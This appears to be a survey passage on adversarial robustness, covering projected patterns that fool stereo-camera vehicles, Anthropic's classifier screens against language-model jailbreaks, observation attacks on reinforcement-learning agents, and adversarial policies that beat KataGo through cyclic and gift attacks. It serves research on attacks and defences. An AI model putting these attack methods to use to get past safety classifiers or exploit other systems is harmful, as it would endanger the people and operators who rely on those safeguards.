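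Attacks in the physical world have no natural limit on how much they can change the pixels, and they may need little knowledge of the model. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a weakness in systems that judge distance with two cameras. These systems find the same point in both images and calculate its distance from the gap between the two positions. In a repeated pattern, such as the stripes of a fence, the stripes look much alike, so the system can match the wrong pair and misjudge the distance.

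A team led by Sara Rampazzi, with partners at two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. A small pattern in the right place could be enough. The team found the same weakness in several sensors and in both conventional algorithms and AI models, which suggests that it comes from matching two images and not only from how neural networks learn. Rampazzi noted that such patterns also occur without an attacker.

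This affects what kind of defence is likely to work. The researchers changed the conventional software to recognise repetition and avoid the wrong match, and modified the AI models to respond differently to repetition, rather than adding examples of troublesome patterns as adversarial training would. They tested the changes in simulation and on a real vehicle. The University of Florida announcement gives no figures for how often the defences work or whether they make distance estimates worse in ordinary scenes, so the case is better evidence that the systems share a weakness than that it can be fixed without losing performance.

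Language models also face inputs of any form, and adaptive attackers have defeated most published defences for them. Some companies therefore add separate classifiers that screen what users send and what the model writes. Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that these classifiers cut the success rate of attacks in an automated test from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and running the system took 23.7% more computation.

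The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It sent only suspicious exchanges to its most compute-intensive classifier, so it used about one-fortieth of the compute of a simpler version that examined every exchange. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness.

These drawbacks are much smaller than the loss of clean accuracy in robust image classifiers. One likely reason is that the safety classifiers screen for a narrow range of dangerous requests, and nearly all ordinary requests are nothing like them. An image classifier, by contrast, has to separate cats from dogs, and many ordinary pictures lie near the boundary between the two. However, the success rates come from the developer's own tests.

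## Reinforcement learning agents under attacks on their observations

One mistake by a reinforcement learning agent can affect everything that follows, whereas a classifier that gets one picture wrong can still get the next one right. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a game screen or the joint angles of a robot, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a numerical reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. During training, the agent tries out actions, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

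*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) uses the example of a narrow bridge to show how one altered observation can do lasting harm. An agent that takes a wrong step on open ground can correct it with the next one, but the same step on the bridge ends the attempt, and the agent loses all the reward it would have earned on the other side.

Sandy Huang and colleagues first demonstrated attacks on observations in 2017, using the fast gradient sign method on the screens of Atari video games. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an ordinary agent won every point at Pong, for a return of 21. When PGD changed each pixel by at most 1/255, the agent lost every point, for a return of −21. An agent's natural return is what it earns without an attacker, and its robust return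 is what it earns with one. As with robust accuracy, attack tests give only an upper estimate of robust return.

### False observations of a true state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave these attacks a mathematical form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state s and the action a determine the probability p of each next state s′ and the reward R. Here, an attacker shows the agent a false state ŝ from a set B(s), such as all states within a perturbation budget. The agent acts on the false state, but the environment moves on from the true one. Against the strongest attacker, the value of a state under policy π is

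$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The discount γ, often 0.99, is the factor by which a reward loses weight with each step of delay.

For a fixed policy, finding the strongest attacker is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's actions are the false observations, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes alternately training an agent and such an attacker. The learned attack, known as SA-RL, has since become a standard test.

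Finding the best policy is harder, because there may not be one that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues proved this with a three-state example, but two states are enough. In state A, the agent earns 1 by moving to B and nothing by staying. In state B, it earns 1 by staying and nothing by moving back to A. The attacker can make either state look like the other. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

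| Policy | Return from A and from B, no attacker | Return from A, attacked | Return from B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in A, stay in B | 100 and 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 and 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always move | 50.3 and 49.7 | 50.3 | 49.7 |
| Toss a coin | 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the first row is the best without an attacker, but it earns nothing when an attacker swaps the two observations, because the agent then always takes the wrong action. No policy is best in every state under this attack. To earn 100 from B, the agent has to stay whatever it observes, but then it earns nothing from A, where tossing a coin to choose each action earns 50.

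The example also contains a real trade-off. Suppose the agent starts in A or B equally often. An attacker who always shows A makes the observation useless, and every policy that ignores its observations averages exactly 50. So no policy can guarantee an average above 50, and any policy that guarantees 50 earns only 50 when nobody attacks. As in the theorems on image classification, the trade-off arises because the attacker can make two cases with different right answers look the same.

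The argument assumes that the agent uses only its current observation. After a single step, an agent that remembered its last action and reward would know which state it was in, and could then earn almost the full return. Zhang and colleagues left policies with memory to later work.

They also proved that an attack can do only limited harm if it barely changes the policy's action probabilities. The bound is too loose to be a practical guarantee. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies the change in probabilities by about 19,800 times the largest reward, while the whole return is at most 100 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore uninformative once the probabilities can shift by more than about half a percentage point. But it led to a training method that penalizes changes in the action probabilities under attacks within the budget, much like the second term of TRADES.

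On Humanoid, a simulated walking body whose state has 376 numbers, this penalty raised the natural return from 5,271 to 6,624 and the lowest return under five attacks from 884 to 6,074. Training directly on attacked observations, which works for image classifiers, failed. When the attacker altered half of the training steps, the natural return fell to 234.

### When the ordinary optimum is also robust

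Li and colleagues asked what happens if the attacker cannot make a state look like one that calls for a different action. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible with no attacker. Their condition is that every state s and every allowed false state ŝ have the same best action:

$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s, a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s, a).$$

Under this condition, the ordinary optimal policy picks the right action whatever the attacker shows it, so the attack doesn't reduce its reward. No policy can get more reward under attack than the best policy gets without one, so the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, limited the attacker to changes that meet this condition and concluded that robustness need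 not reduce natural performance.

The result follows almost immediately from the condition, so how widely it applies depends on how often the condition holds. Li and colleagues argued that exceptions are rare, because a state can violate the condition only if it lies within the attack budget of a state where two actions tie for best or where Q* jumps. They expected such states to be nearly absent from complex tasks, and estimated that the share of exceptions shrinks like ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions.

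This estimate is too optimistic. If the best action is "left" in one region and "right" in a neighbouring one, and Q* is continuous, there must be a boundary where the two actions tie. The states within ε of that boundary form a band whose width is proportional to ε, not to εᵈ. In many dimensions, even a thin band can contain most of the space. The Atari agents see 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, or 7,056 values. Suppose all possible screens were equally likely and the best action depended on whether the average brightness was above one half. A change of 1/255 per pixel could then switch the best action on about 75% of screens.

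When a ball or a car moves by even one pixel on a real game screen, some values usually change by far more than 1/255, so a false screen within the budget still shows the same situation. The condition is therefore plausible for Atari at this budget, for the same reason that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are well separated.

Experimental results are consistent with this. Li and colleagues trained a network to estimate the return of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Ordinary training reduces the average error of these estimates, which can leave large errors close to almost every observation. Their method, CAR-DQN, instead finds the largest error within the perturbation budget around each observation and reduces it. The table shows returns with and without a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255.

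| Game | Ordinary training, natural | Ordinary training, attacked | CAR-DQN, natural | CAR-DQN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 | 27 | 1,356 | 1,357 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 | 0 | 49,500 | 48,230 |

Robustness and performance barely trade off in these games, unlike in image classification. However, the perturbation budget is an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the games have only a few actions.

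The theory is harder to apply to simulated robots. Their observations are joint angles and velocities, and their actions are forces that can take any value in a range. The best force generally changes slightly whenever a joint angle changes, so the condition hardly ever holds exactly. The theorem also doesn't cover these tasks, because it assumes a finite number of actions. A slightly wrong force may reduce performance only a little, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

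### Worst-case training on simulated robots

In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025), Li, Lv and colleagues compared ordinary training with worst-case training, which maximises the return under the strongest attacker. Both used PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The agents controlled four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and the four-legged Ant. Because results vary a lot between training runs, the team trained 17 agents per method and reported the median.

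Each agent faced six attacks. One added random noise, and another searched for the false observation that changed the agent's action most. Two used learned estimates of how good each action was. The last two, SA-RL and PA-AD, were trained attackers. SA-RL chooses the false observation directly, while PA-AD chooses a harmful action and then searches for an observation that makes the agent take it. "Worst" in the table is the lowest average return under any of the six attacks. The last two columns show BARPO, the team's own method.

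| Task and budget | Ordinary, natural | Ordinary, worst | Worst-case training, natural | Worst-case training, worst | BARPO, natural | BARPO, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

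Worst-case training made every agent more robust but cut natural return by 32% on Hopper, 55% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant.

Li and colleagues blame the training process rather than a conflict between robustness and performance. Training improves a policy in small steps and stops when no small change helps. The strongest attacker greatly reduces the return of fragile policies but barely affects robust ones. If the path from a mediocre robust policy to a good one passes through fragile policies, small steps along it lower the return under attack, so training stays at the mediocre policy. In a simple example, training got stuck this way from about a third of starting policies.

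BARPO trains against a weaker attacker. Instead of minimising the return, this attacker picks the false observation that changes the action probabilities most:

$$\hat s = \arg\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big).$$

The policy then learns to maximise its return under that attacker. A large change of action is often, but not always, harmful, so fragile policies lose less and training can pass through them. BARPO also mixes in the ordinary training objective, with a weight that the experimenter sets.

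The results support the idea of traps. BARPO achieved a higher worst-case return than worst-case training on all four tasks, so worst-case training had not found the policy with the highest worst-case return. BARPO also recovered 94% of the lost natural return on HalfCheetah and 90% on Ant. On Hopper and Walker2d, its natural return was higher than that of ordinary training.

Using the weaker attacker alone recovered about 60% of the lost natural return on HalfCheetah and about half on Ant. Adding the ordinary objective to worst-case training, without changing the attacker, restored HalfCheetah's natural return to 4,997 and left its worst-case return almost unchanged at about 1,090. The HalfCheetah agent could therefore be about as robust without losing 72% of its natural return.

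Older methods also avoid most of the loss. In the same tests, Zhang and colleagues' penalty gave natural returns of 4,780 on HalfCheetah and 5,367 on Ant, with worst-case returns of 1,443 and 2,355. The severe trade-off is therefore specific to plain worst-case training. BARPO's main advantage over the older methods is a higher worst-case return, but under the worst attack it still loses a third of its return on HalfCheetah and nearly two thirds on Hopper.

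### Attacks that leave the task solvable

The January 2026 paper by Schott and colleagues also weakens the training attack, but adjusts its strength to the situation. An attack that is harmless on open ground may make a bridge impossible to cross, and an agent that can never succeed has no reward to learn from. Their rule is that each attack must leave a fixed share α of the threatened return within reach:

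$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(Q^*(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

Q labeled "attack" is the best return that a policy adapted to this attack could achieve, and Q labeled "worst" is the best return that a policy could achieve under the strongest attack. If the best return is 100 without an attacker and 20 under the strongest attack, then α = 0.3 requires that a policy adapted to the attack could still achieve a return of at least 44.

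The method splits an attack into a direction and a size. A separate network learns to predict the return for each size of attack in each situation, and the method uses these predictions to choose the size. In a small grid world with one goal and several deadly squares, planning for the worst case made the agent so cautious that it never went to the goal, but with α = 0.3 it did reach it. Schott and colleagues found that policies trained with intermediate values of α withstood attacks of a wide range of sizes and kept their performance without attacks. These policies did better than ones trained with attacks of fixed or random size.

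The choice of α also determines how much natural return the agent gives up for safety. The agent switches to a safer action roughly when the gain under the strongest attack exceeds α/(1 − α) times the natural return lost. At α = 0.3, it would give up 10 points of natural return to gain a little over 4 in the worst case. If the strongest attack could destroy all reward everywhere, the rule would not change the ranking of actions, so the ordinary optimal policy would remain optimal. This resembles the condition of Li and colleagues, but the trainer imposes it on the training attacks. Real attackers have no reason to leave the task solvable, so testing still requires full-strength attacks.

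### Advis and a much larger attack test

Learned attackers are expensive to train alongside an agent. Advis, which Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) introduced in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* in September, estimates the worst-case return from the experience that ordinary training has already collected. It first computes bounds on how far an attacker could shift the policy's output. From these it works out the lowest probability that each good action could have under attack, and the highest probability that each bad one could have. It then reweights each recorded sequence of steps by

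$$\rho = \prod_k \frac{\pi_{\text{worst}}(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid s_k)}.$$

Suppose an attack could lower the probability of a good action from 0.8 to 0.4 at one step, and raise that of a bad action from 0.1 to 0.3 at the next. The probabilities change by factors of 0.5 and 3, so the return from a sequence containing both actions is weighted by their product, 1.5. The weighted average of the returns estimates what the agent would earn under attack, and training penalises a low estimate or a large drop from the return without an attack. Over many steps the product can shrink towards zero or grow very large, so Advis uses short stretches of experience and raises the attack budget gradually.

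Andam and colleagues also made the test much harder by training 2,328 attackers against each agent, compared with the usual 30 to 200. They did this because they found that the attacker's training settings, such as the learning rate, that worked best against one defence often failed against another. The table compares Advis with whichever of five other robust methods had the highest natural return. "Penalty" is the method of Zhang and colleagues, and WocaR-RL is a 2022 method that trains an extra network to estimate worst-case returns.

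| Task | Advis, natural | Advis, worst | Highest natural return of the others | Worst return of that agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,781 | 4,111 | 5,666 (WocaR-RL) | −89 |
| Hopper | 2,600 | 1,569 | 3,555 (penalty) | 1,129 |
| Walker2d | 4,627 | 2,155 | 6,403 (WocaR-RL) | 185 |

Advis had the highest worst-case return of the six methods on every task, but its return without attacks was 16% to 28% below the highest. The comparison did not include an undefended agent, so it does not show how much return is lost in total by making an agent robust. On Walker2d, Advis led when Andam and colleagues averaged over the strongest 2% of attackers or fewer, but the penalty method did better when they included more.

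Such scores are uncertain. WocaR-RL's worst-case return on HalfCheetah, for example, was 2,270 in the December 2025 study and −89 here. The two teams trained their agents differently and used different versions of the simulator, so the larger set of attackers may explain only part of the drop. BARPO has not been tested against this larger set, and its worst-case returns could also be too high.

### Attacks on actions and on the environment

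An attacker may instead change the agent's actions. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) let the attacker add a bounded change to every action, such as a small extra force at each joint. They proved that repeatedly evaluating a policy against its strongest attacker and then improving it leads to an optimal robust policy. The agent still sees the true state, so the attacker cannot make two states look alike, which caused the problem in the example with states A and B.

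An optimal robust policy can still earn less reward when nobody attacks. For example, if an attacker can push the agent off a narrow bridge, the robust policy may take a longer route, which wastes time if no attack comes. Nie and colleagues' practical algorithm therefore weights natural return and robust return separately, and it has a special step for cases where improving one would harm the other.

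Other attacks change the environment itself, for example a robot's mass or the friction of the floor. For problems small enough that a computer can list every state, a standard planning method finds the policy that does best under the worst such change. The drawback is that if the allowed changes are large, this policy may be to avoid the task, as in Schott and colleagues' grid world.

### Certificates for policies

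The bounds that certify image classifiers also work on policies. For a game with a fixed list of actions, a program can prove that no change within the budget alters the agent's action on a given screen. Zhang and colleagues reported the share of decisions with such a proof, called the action certification rate. At a budget of 1/255, the CAR-DQN agents in the table above had rates of 98.5% on Pong, 98.1% on Freeway, 96.9% on BankHeist and 94.7% on RoadRunner, while the ordinary agents had 0%. These proofs are good evidence that CAR-DQN withstood PGD because it is robust, not because PGD failed to find the right attack.

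A certificate of this kind covers a single decision, not the return from a whole episode. At a rate of 98%, an episode of 1,000 decisions has about 20 that an attacker might be able to change, and one of them could be the step on the bridge. If every decision in an episode has a certificate, the attacker can't change any of them and the agent earns its natural return. In Li and colleagues' tests, an agent trained with the penalty of Zhang and colleagues had a certification rate of 100% on Freeway, but its natural return was 30.0, compared with 33.9 for the ordinary agent. CAR-DQN had a slightly lower certification rate but kept almost all of the ordinary agent's return.

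When an agent's actions are forces, the same bounds limit how far an attacker can shift each force, but small shifts can add up over an episode. In 2022, two groups adapted randomised smoothing to policies. A later group changed the method because earlier versions had overestimated robustness.

### The missing ceiling in simulated control

A simulator records the true state and the full return, so researchers can measure an attack's effect exactly, without judging whether an altered observation still deserves its old label. They can also easily run thousands of attackers against one agent. But no one knows the highest return possible on these tasks. On CIFAR-10, the best undefended model scores 99.5%, so a robust model that matched it would have almost nothing left to gain. An undefended simulated robot, by contrast, may be poorly trained. Robust training raised natural return on Humanoid,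 Hopper and Walker2d, which is hard to explain if the undefended agents were already close to the best possible policy. Matching an undefended agent is therefore an easier standard than matching an undefended classifier.

The highest possible robust return is also unknown. Hopper's fall from 3,684 to 1,340 under BARPO could come from poor training, or from observations that no longer contain enough information to keep the robot upright. Calculating the best achievable return under attack would distinguish these causes, but so far this is feasible only for very small problems.

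The budgets have no clear physical meaning either. A change of 0.15 in a rescaled joint reading does not correspond to any particular fault or attack on a real sensor. These tests also cover only attackers that interfere with the agent directly, but an opponent in a game can cause failures just by how it plays.

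## Go programs under adversarial opponents

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to make a particular opponent fail through ordinary play alone. Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2020 with pairs of competing simulated humanoid robots. Those robots were less skilled than people, so their weaknesses might have come from limited ability. The best Go programs are far stronger than any person, so limited ability would not explain their weaknesses.

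### Why Go should be an easy case

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and the one who controls more of it wins. White gets a few extra points for moving second, usually including a half point that rules out ties. One of the two colours can therefore always force a win, although nobody knows how to play perfectly. If the players swap colours equally, a perfect player loses at most half of its games, whatever the opponent does. Let V(π, π′) be the share of games that policy π wins against π′. The exploitability of π is how far its worst result falls below one half:

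$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \min_{\pi'} V(\pi, \pi').$$

A Go program's exploitability is the best possible opponent's win rate against it minus 0.5. A program that loses 97% of its games to an adversary therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.47. Perfect play has an exploitability of zero, so the strongest possible player is also the most robust. This means Go has no counterpart to the conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their classification task.

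In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) give two further reasons for optimism. The attacker has only a limited set of legal moves each turn, and training already consists of games against an opponent trying to win. But Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so every real program must have weaknesses, and the practical question is how hard they are to find.

### How an adversary learned to beat KataGo

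KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program, and it learns by playing against itself (self-play). Its network estimates the chance of winning from a position and gives each possible move a probability. A tree search uses these outputs to explore continuations before KataGo moves. The amount of search is measured in visits, each of which adds roughly one position to the search.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a much smaller network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. A Go program's search normally assumes the opponent chooses moves the way the program does. The adversary's search instead took the opponent's replies from KataGo's network, which it could run on any position without seeing the weights. An untrained network would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so the adversary first played against an early version.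 As it started winning, it moved on to later versions and deeper KataGo search.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends after two passes in a row, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the literal computer rules. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They repeated the training against that version and found a more serious weakness.

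A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the adversary places a small group where KataGo will surround it, and KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few empty points left next to it, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically puts its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

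The cyclic adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. But most amateurs can beat the adversary, so it wins by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by playing Go well.

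People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. He won even when the program started with nine extra stones. The weakness is not specific to KataGo, since the trained adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against.

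### Three definitions of robustness

A perturbation budget makes no sense in Go, so Tseng and colleagues proposed three other standards.

Human robustness means that a Go program never loses a game that a person of ordinary skill could reliably have won by taking over from it. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, but gives no hint about the right move.

A Go program's training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games against it while using no more computation per move than the program does. Nobody can try every training method, so experiments give only an upper bound. For an adversary that wins half of its games, the figure can't exceed the computation used to train the program itself, because a copy of the program would win half the games.

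Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a Go program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more. The natural comparison is how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself that uses a fixed amount of search.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded to the cyclic attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written cyclic positions. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked later networks and tested two defences of their own. The table lists the main results from both papers. Its compute figures include the training of any earlier network used as a starting point.

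| Victim | Adversary | Adversary's compute, relative to victim's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
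| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Final adversary of the series | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | New cyclic | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. That recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. The attack works much less well when KataGo searches beyond about 1,000 visits, because the damage always comes within a few moves of the mistake and a deeper search can find it. In the cyclic attack, which does involve a ring, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture.

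Wu added positions from both December 2023 attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits. But the team then retrained an older cyclic adversary, which won most of its games against this network even at 65,536 visits. The retraining took 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), compared with about 41,500 to train the network.

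For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With moderate search, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the final adversary still won 42% of games against the last version at 65,536 visits. A win rate below half doesn't by itself prove exploitability as defined above. It is still a poor result for KataGo, because the adversary otherwise plays weakly and an amateur could have prevented the losses.

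This defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games. The undefended starting network won 66% of games against the final version, a gap of about 107 Elo rating points. This is Go's closest equivalent to a loss of clean accuracy. Robustness itself may not have caused the loss, because the team also switched off several features of KataGo's normal training to keep the experiment simple. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists making KataGo immune to the cyclic attack while keeping its full playing strength as an open problem.

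The third defence changed the network's design. The programs known to be vulnerable probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer by self-play until it reached the level of top professionals. It beat professionals in two of three games. The original adversary, which had not trained against the transformer, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

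Board size doesn't fully explain the failure. On a small 11 by 11 board, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning a cyclic position that Black was winning. When the team changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 2%. With four times as much search, the transformer judged the original position correctly.

None of the three defences made the program as robust as a human, since an amateur can stop the cyclic attack by capturing the inner group in time. Extra search also helped the defended programs less against the strongest adversaries than against copies of themselves.

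### ResTNet and the larger KataGo networks

ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks, has done better on a narrower test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained it and a purely convolutional network of the same depth on a million human games. Each network then played the original cyclic adversary 720 times, starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.4% of games and ResTNet in 23.9%.

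ResTNet was also the stronger player, winning 60.9% of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. A better design can therefore improve both strength and resistance to a known attack. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against ResTNet. KataGo's defended networks also did very well against old adversaries but lost to retrained ones, so ResTNet's resistance to a known attack is weak evidence of general robustness.

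KataGo has kept improving. According to its training site, the public run was still going in 2026 and had produced about 95 million training games. A much larger network joined the run in April 2026 and is now the strongest of its reliably rated networks. The ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they do not measure how well a network resists an adversary trained to exploit it. Tseng and colleagues tested networks only up to the May 2024 version and did not include the larger designs that followed.

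### Attacks became costlier

The defences increased the compute needed to train strong attacks. The original adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days to train and won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. Retraining it against the May 2023 network took another 1,155 GPU-days, and it then won only 47%. In the nine-round experiment, the first adversary took 238 GPU-days of extra training and the last took 1,005.

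Attacking a program that does little search still took little compute. One new adversary passed a 60% win rate against the nine-round network at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original adversary needed against undefended KataGo. Its progress then stalled, and it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. More training might have helped, but this is hard to predict, because the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

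Pelrine had mixed success copying the newer attacks by hand. The gift attack worked against KataGo at one visit but failed at 256 and 512. One cyclic variant took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, while another worked on the third attempt at 4,096.

### Superhuman play and perfect play

Nobody can count KataGo's mistakes on a full board, because perfect play is unknown. Even on a 9x9 board, its analysis is still changing. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most openings judged to be draws have stayed stable since 2024, but evaluations of some other variations have swung widely.

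Researchers can measure an agent's play exactly in smaller games such as Connect Four and Chomp, because a solver can calculate the best moves. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with every square below and to the right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (July 2026), Kong, Ram and Yu trained agents for both games with AlphaZero's combination of self-play and tree search, on which KataGo is based. They also trained a second set of agents with hints from the solver.

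| Game and training | Games with no mistake | Best moves chosen in full games | Best moves chosen from random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, self-play | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Connect Four, with hints | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10, self-play | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10, with hints | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11, self-play | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 40.0% |
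| Chomp, 10 by 11, with hints | 60 of 60 | 100% | 82.9% |

The Chomp percentages count only positions that the player to move could win, so every wrong move gave away a win. The Connect Four figures are weaker evidence of bad play because the solver picks the fastest win, so a slower win counts as a mismatch. These agents were also small, and Kong and colleagues did not test them against people. The results therefore show how far agents trained by self-play can remain from perfect play, but not how far superhuman Go programs are from it.

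The last row is the most relevant to adversaries because that agent made no mistakes in games against itself but chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions. A program's games against itself are a poor test of how it handles positions it would not normally reach, and an adversary can look for those positions. Some of the random positions could never arise against this agent, though, because its correct moves would prevent them.

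### Why the weakness persists

One explanation is that KataGo has had too little adversarial training. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think adversarial training might eventually work if attacks could be found with less computation, so that KataGo could train against many more. Their results give some reason for doubt. All the adversaries in the series used a ring, with differences in size, position and inner shape that hardly matter to a person, yet after training against nine of them, KataGo still often lost to the tenth. If KataGo needs examples of each variation, there may be too many variations to cover.

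Self-play may also provide too little variety. When both players overlook the same danger, neither punishes the other's mistake, and the network learns from the result that a lost position is good. Kong and colleagues observed this in Connect Four, where the player to move won from 117 of 814 theoretically lost positions because the opponent also erred. The vision transformer and a comparison network also became more vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary as they grew stronger through self-play.

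However, self-play cannot be the whole explanation, because the convolutional network that Ju and colleagues tested learned only from human games and still lost 70% of games that started with a ring. Such rings may be too rare in both human and self-play games. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods designed directly for unexploitable play, one of which has scaled to Stratego. Neither approach has yet had a comparable test in Go.

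I think the evidence for a general limit is weaker. Amateurs can learn to stop the cyclic attack, so a learner of modest ability can acquire the missing skill, and game theory implies that robustness in Go need not conflict with playing strength. The failure of three defences cannot show that every trainable program has a weakness that is easy to find. However, the gift attack suggests that fixing KataGo's vulnerability to the cyclic attack would leave other weaknesses.

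The attacker also had an important advantage in these experiments because the victim did not learn while the adversary played against it for months. Tseng and colleagues propose letting the program keep learning during the attack. That could make exploits harder to find and shorter-lived, but it would not protect the many copies of a program that people download and run unchanged.
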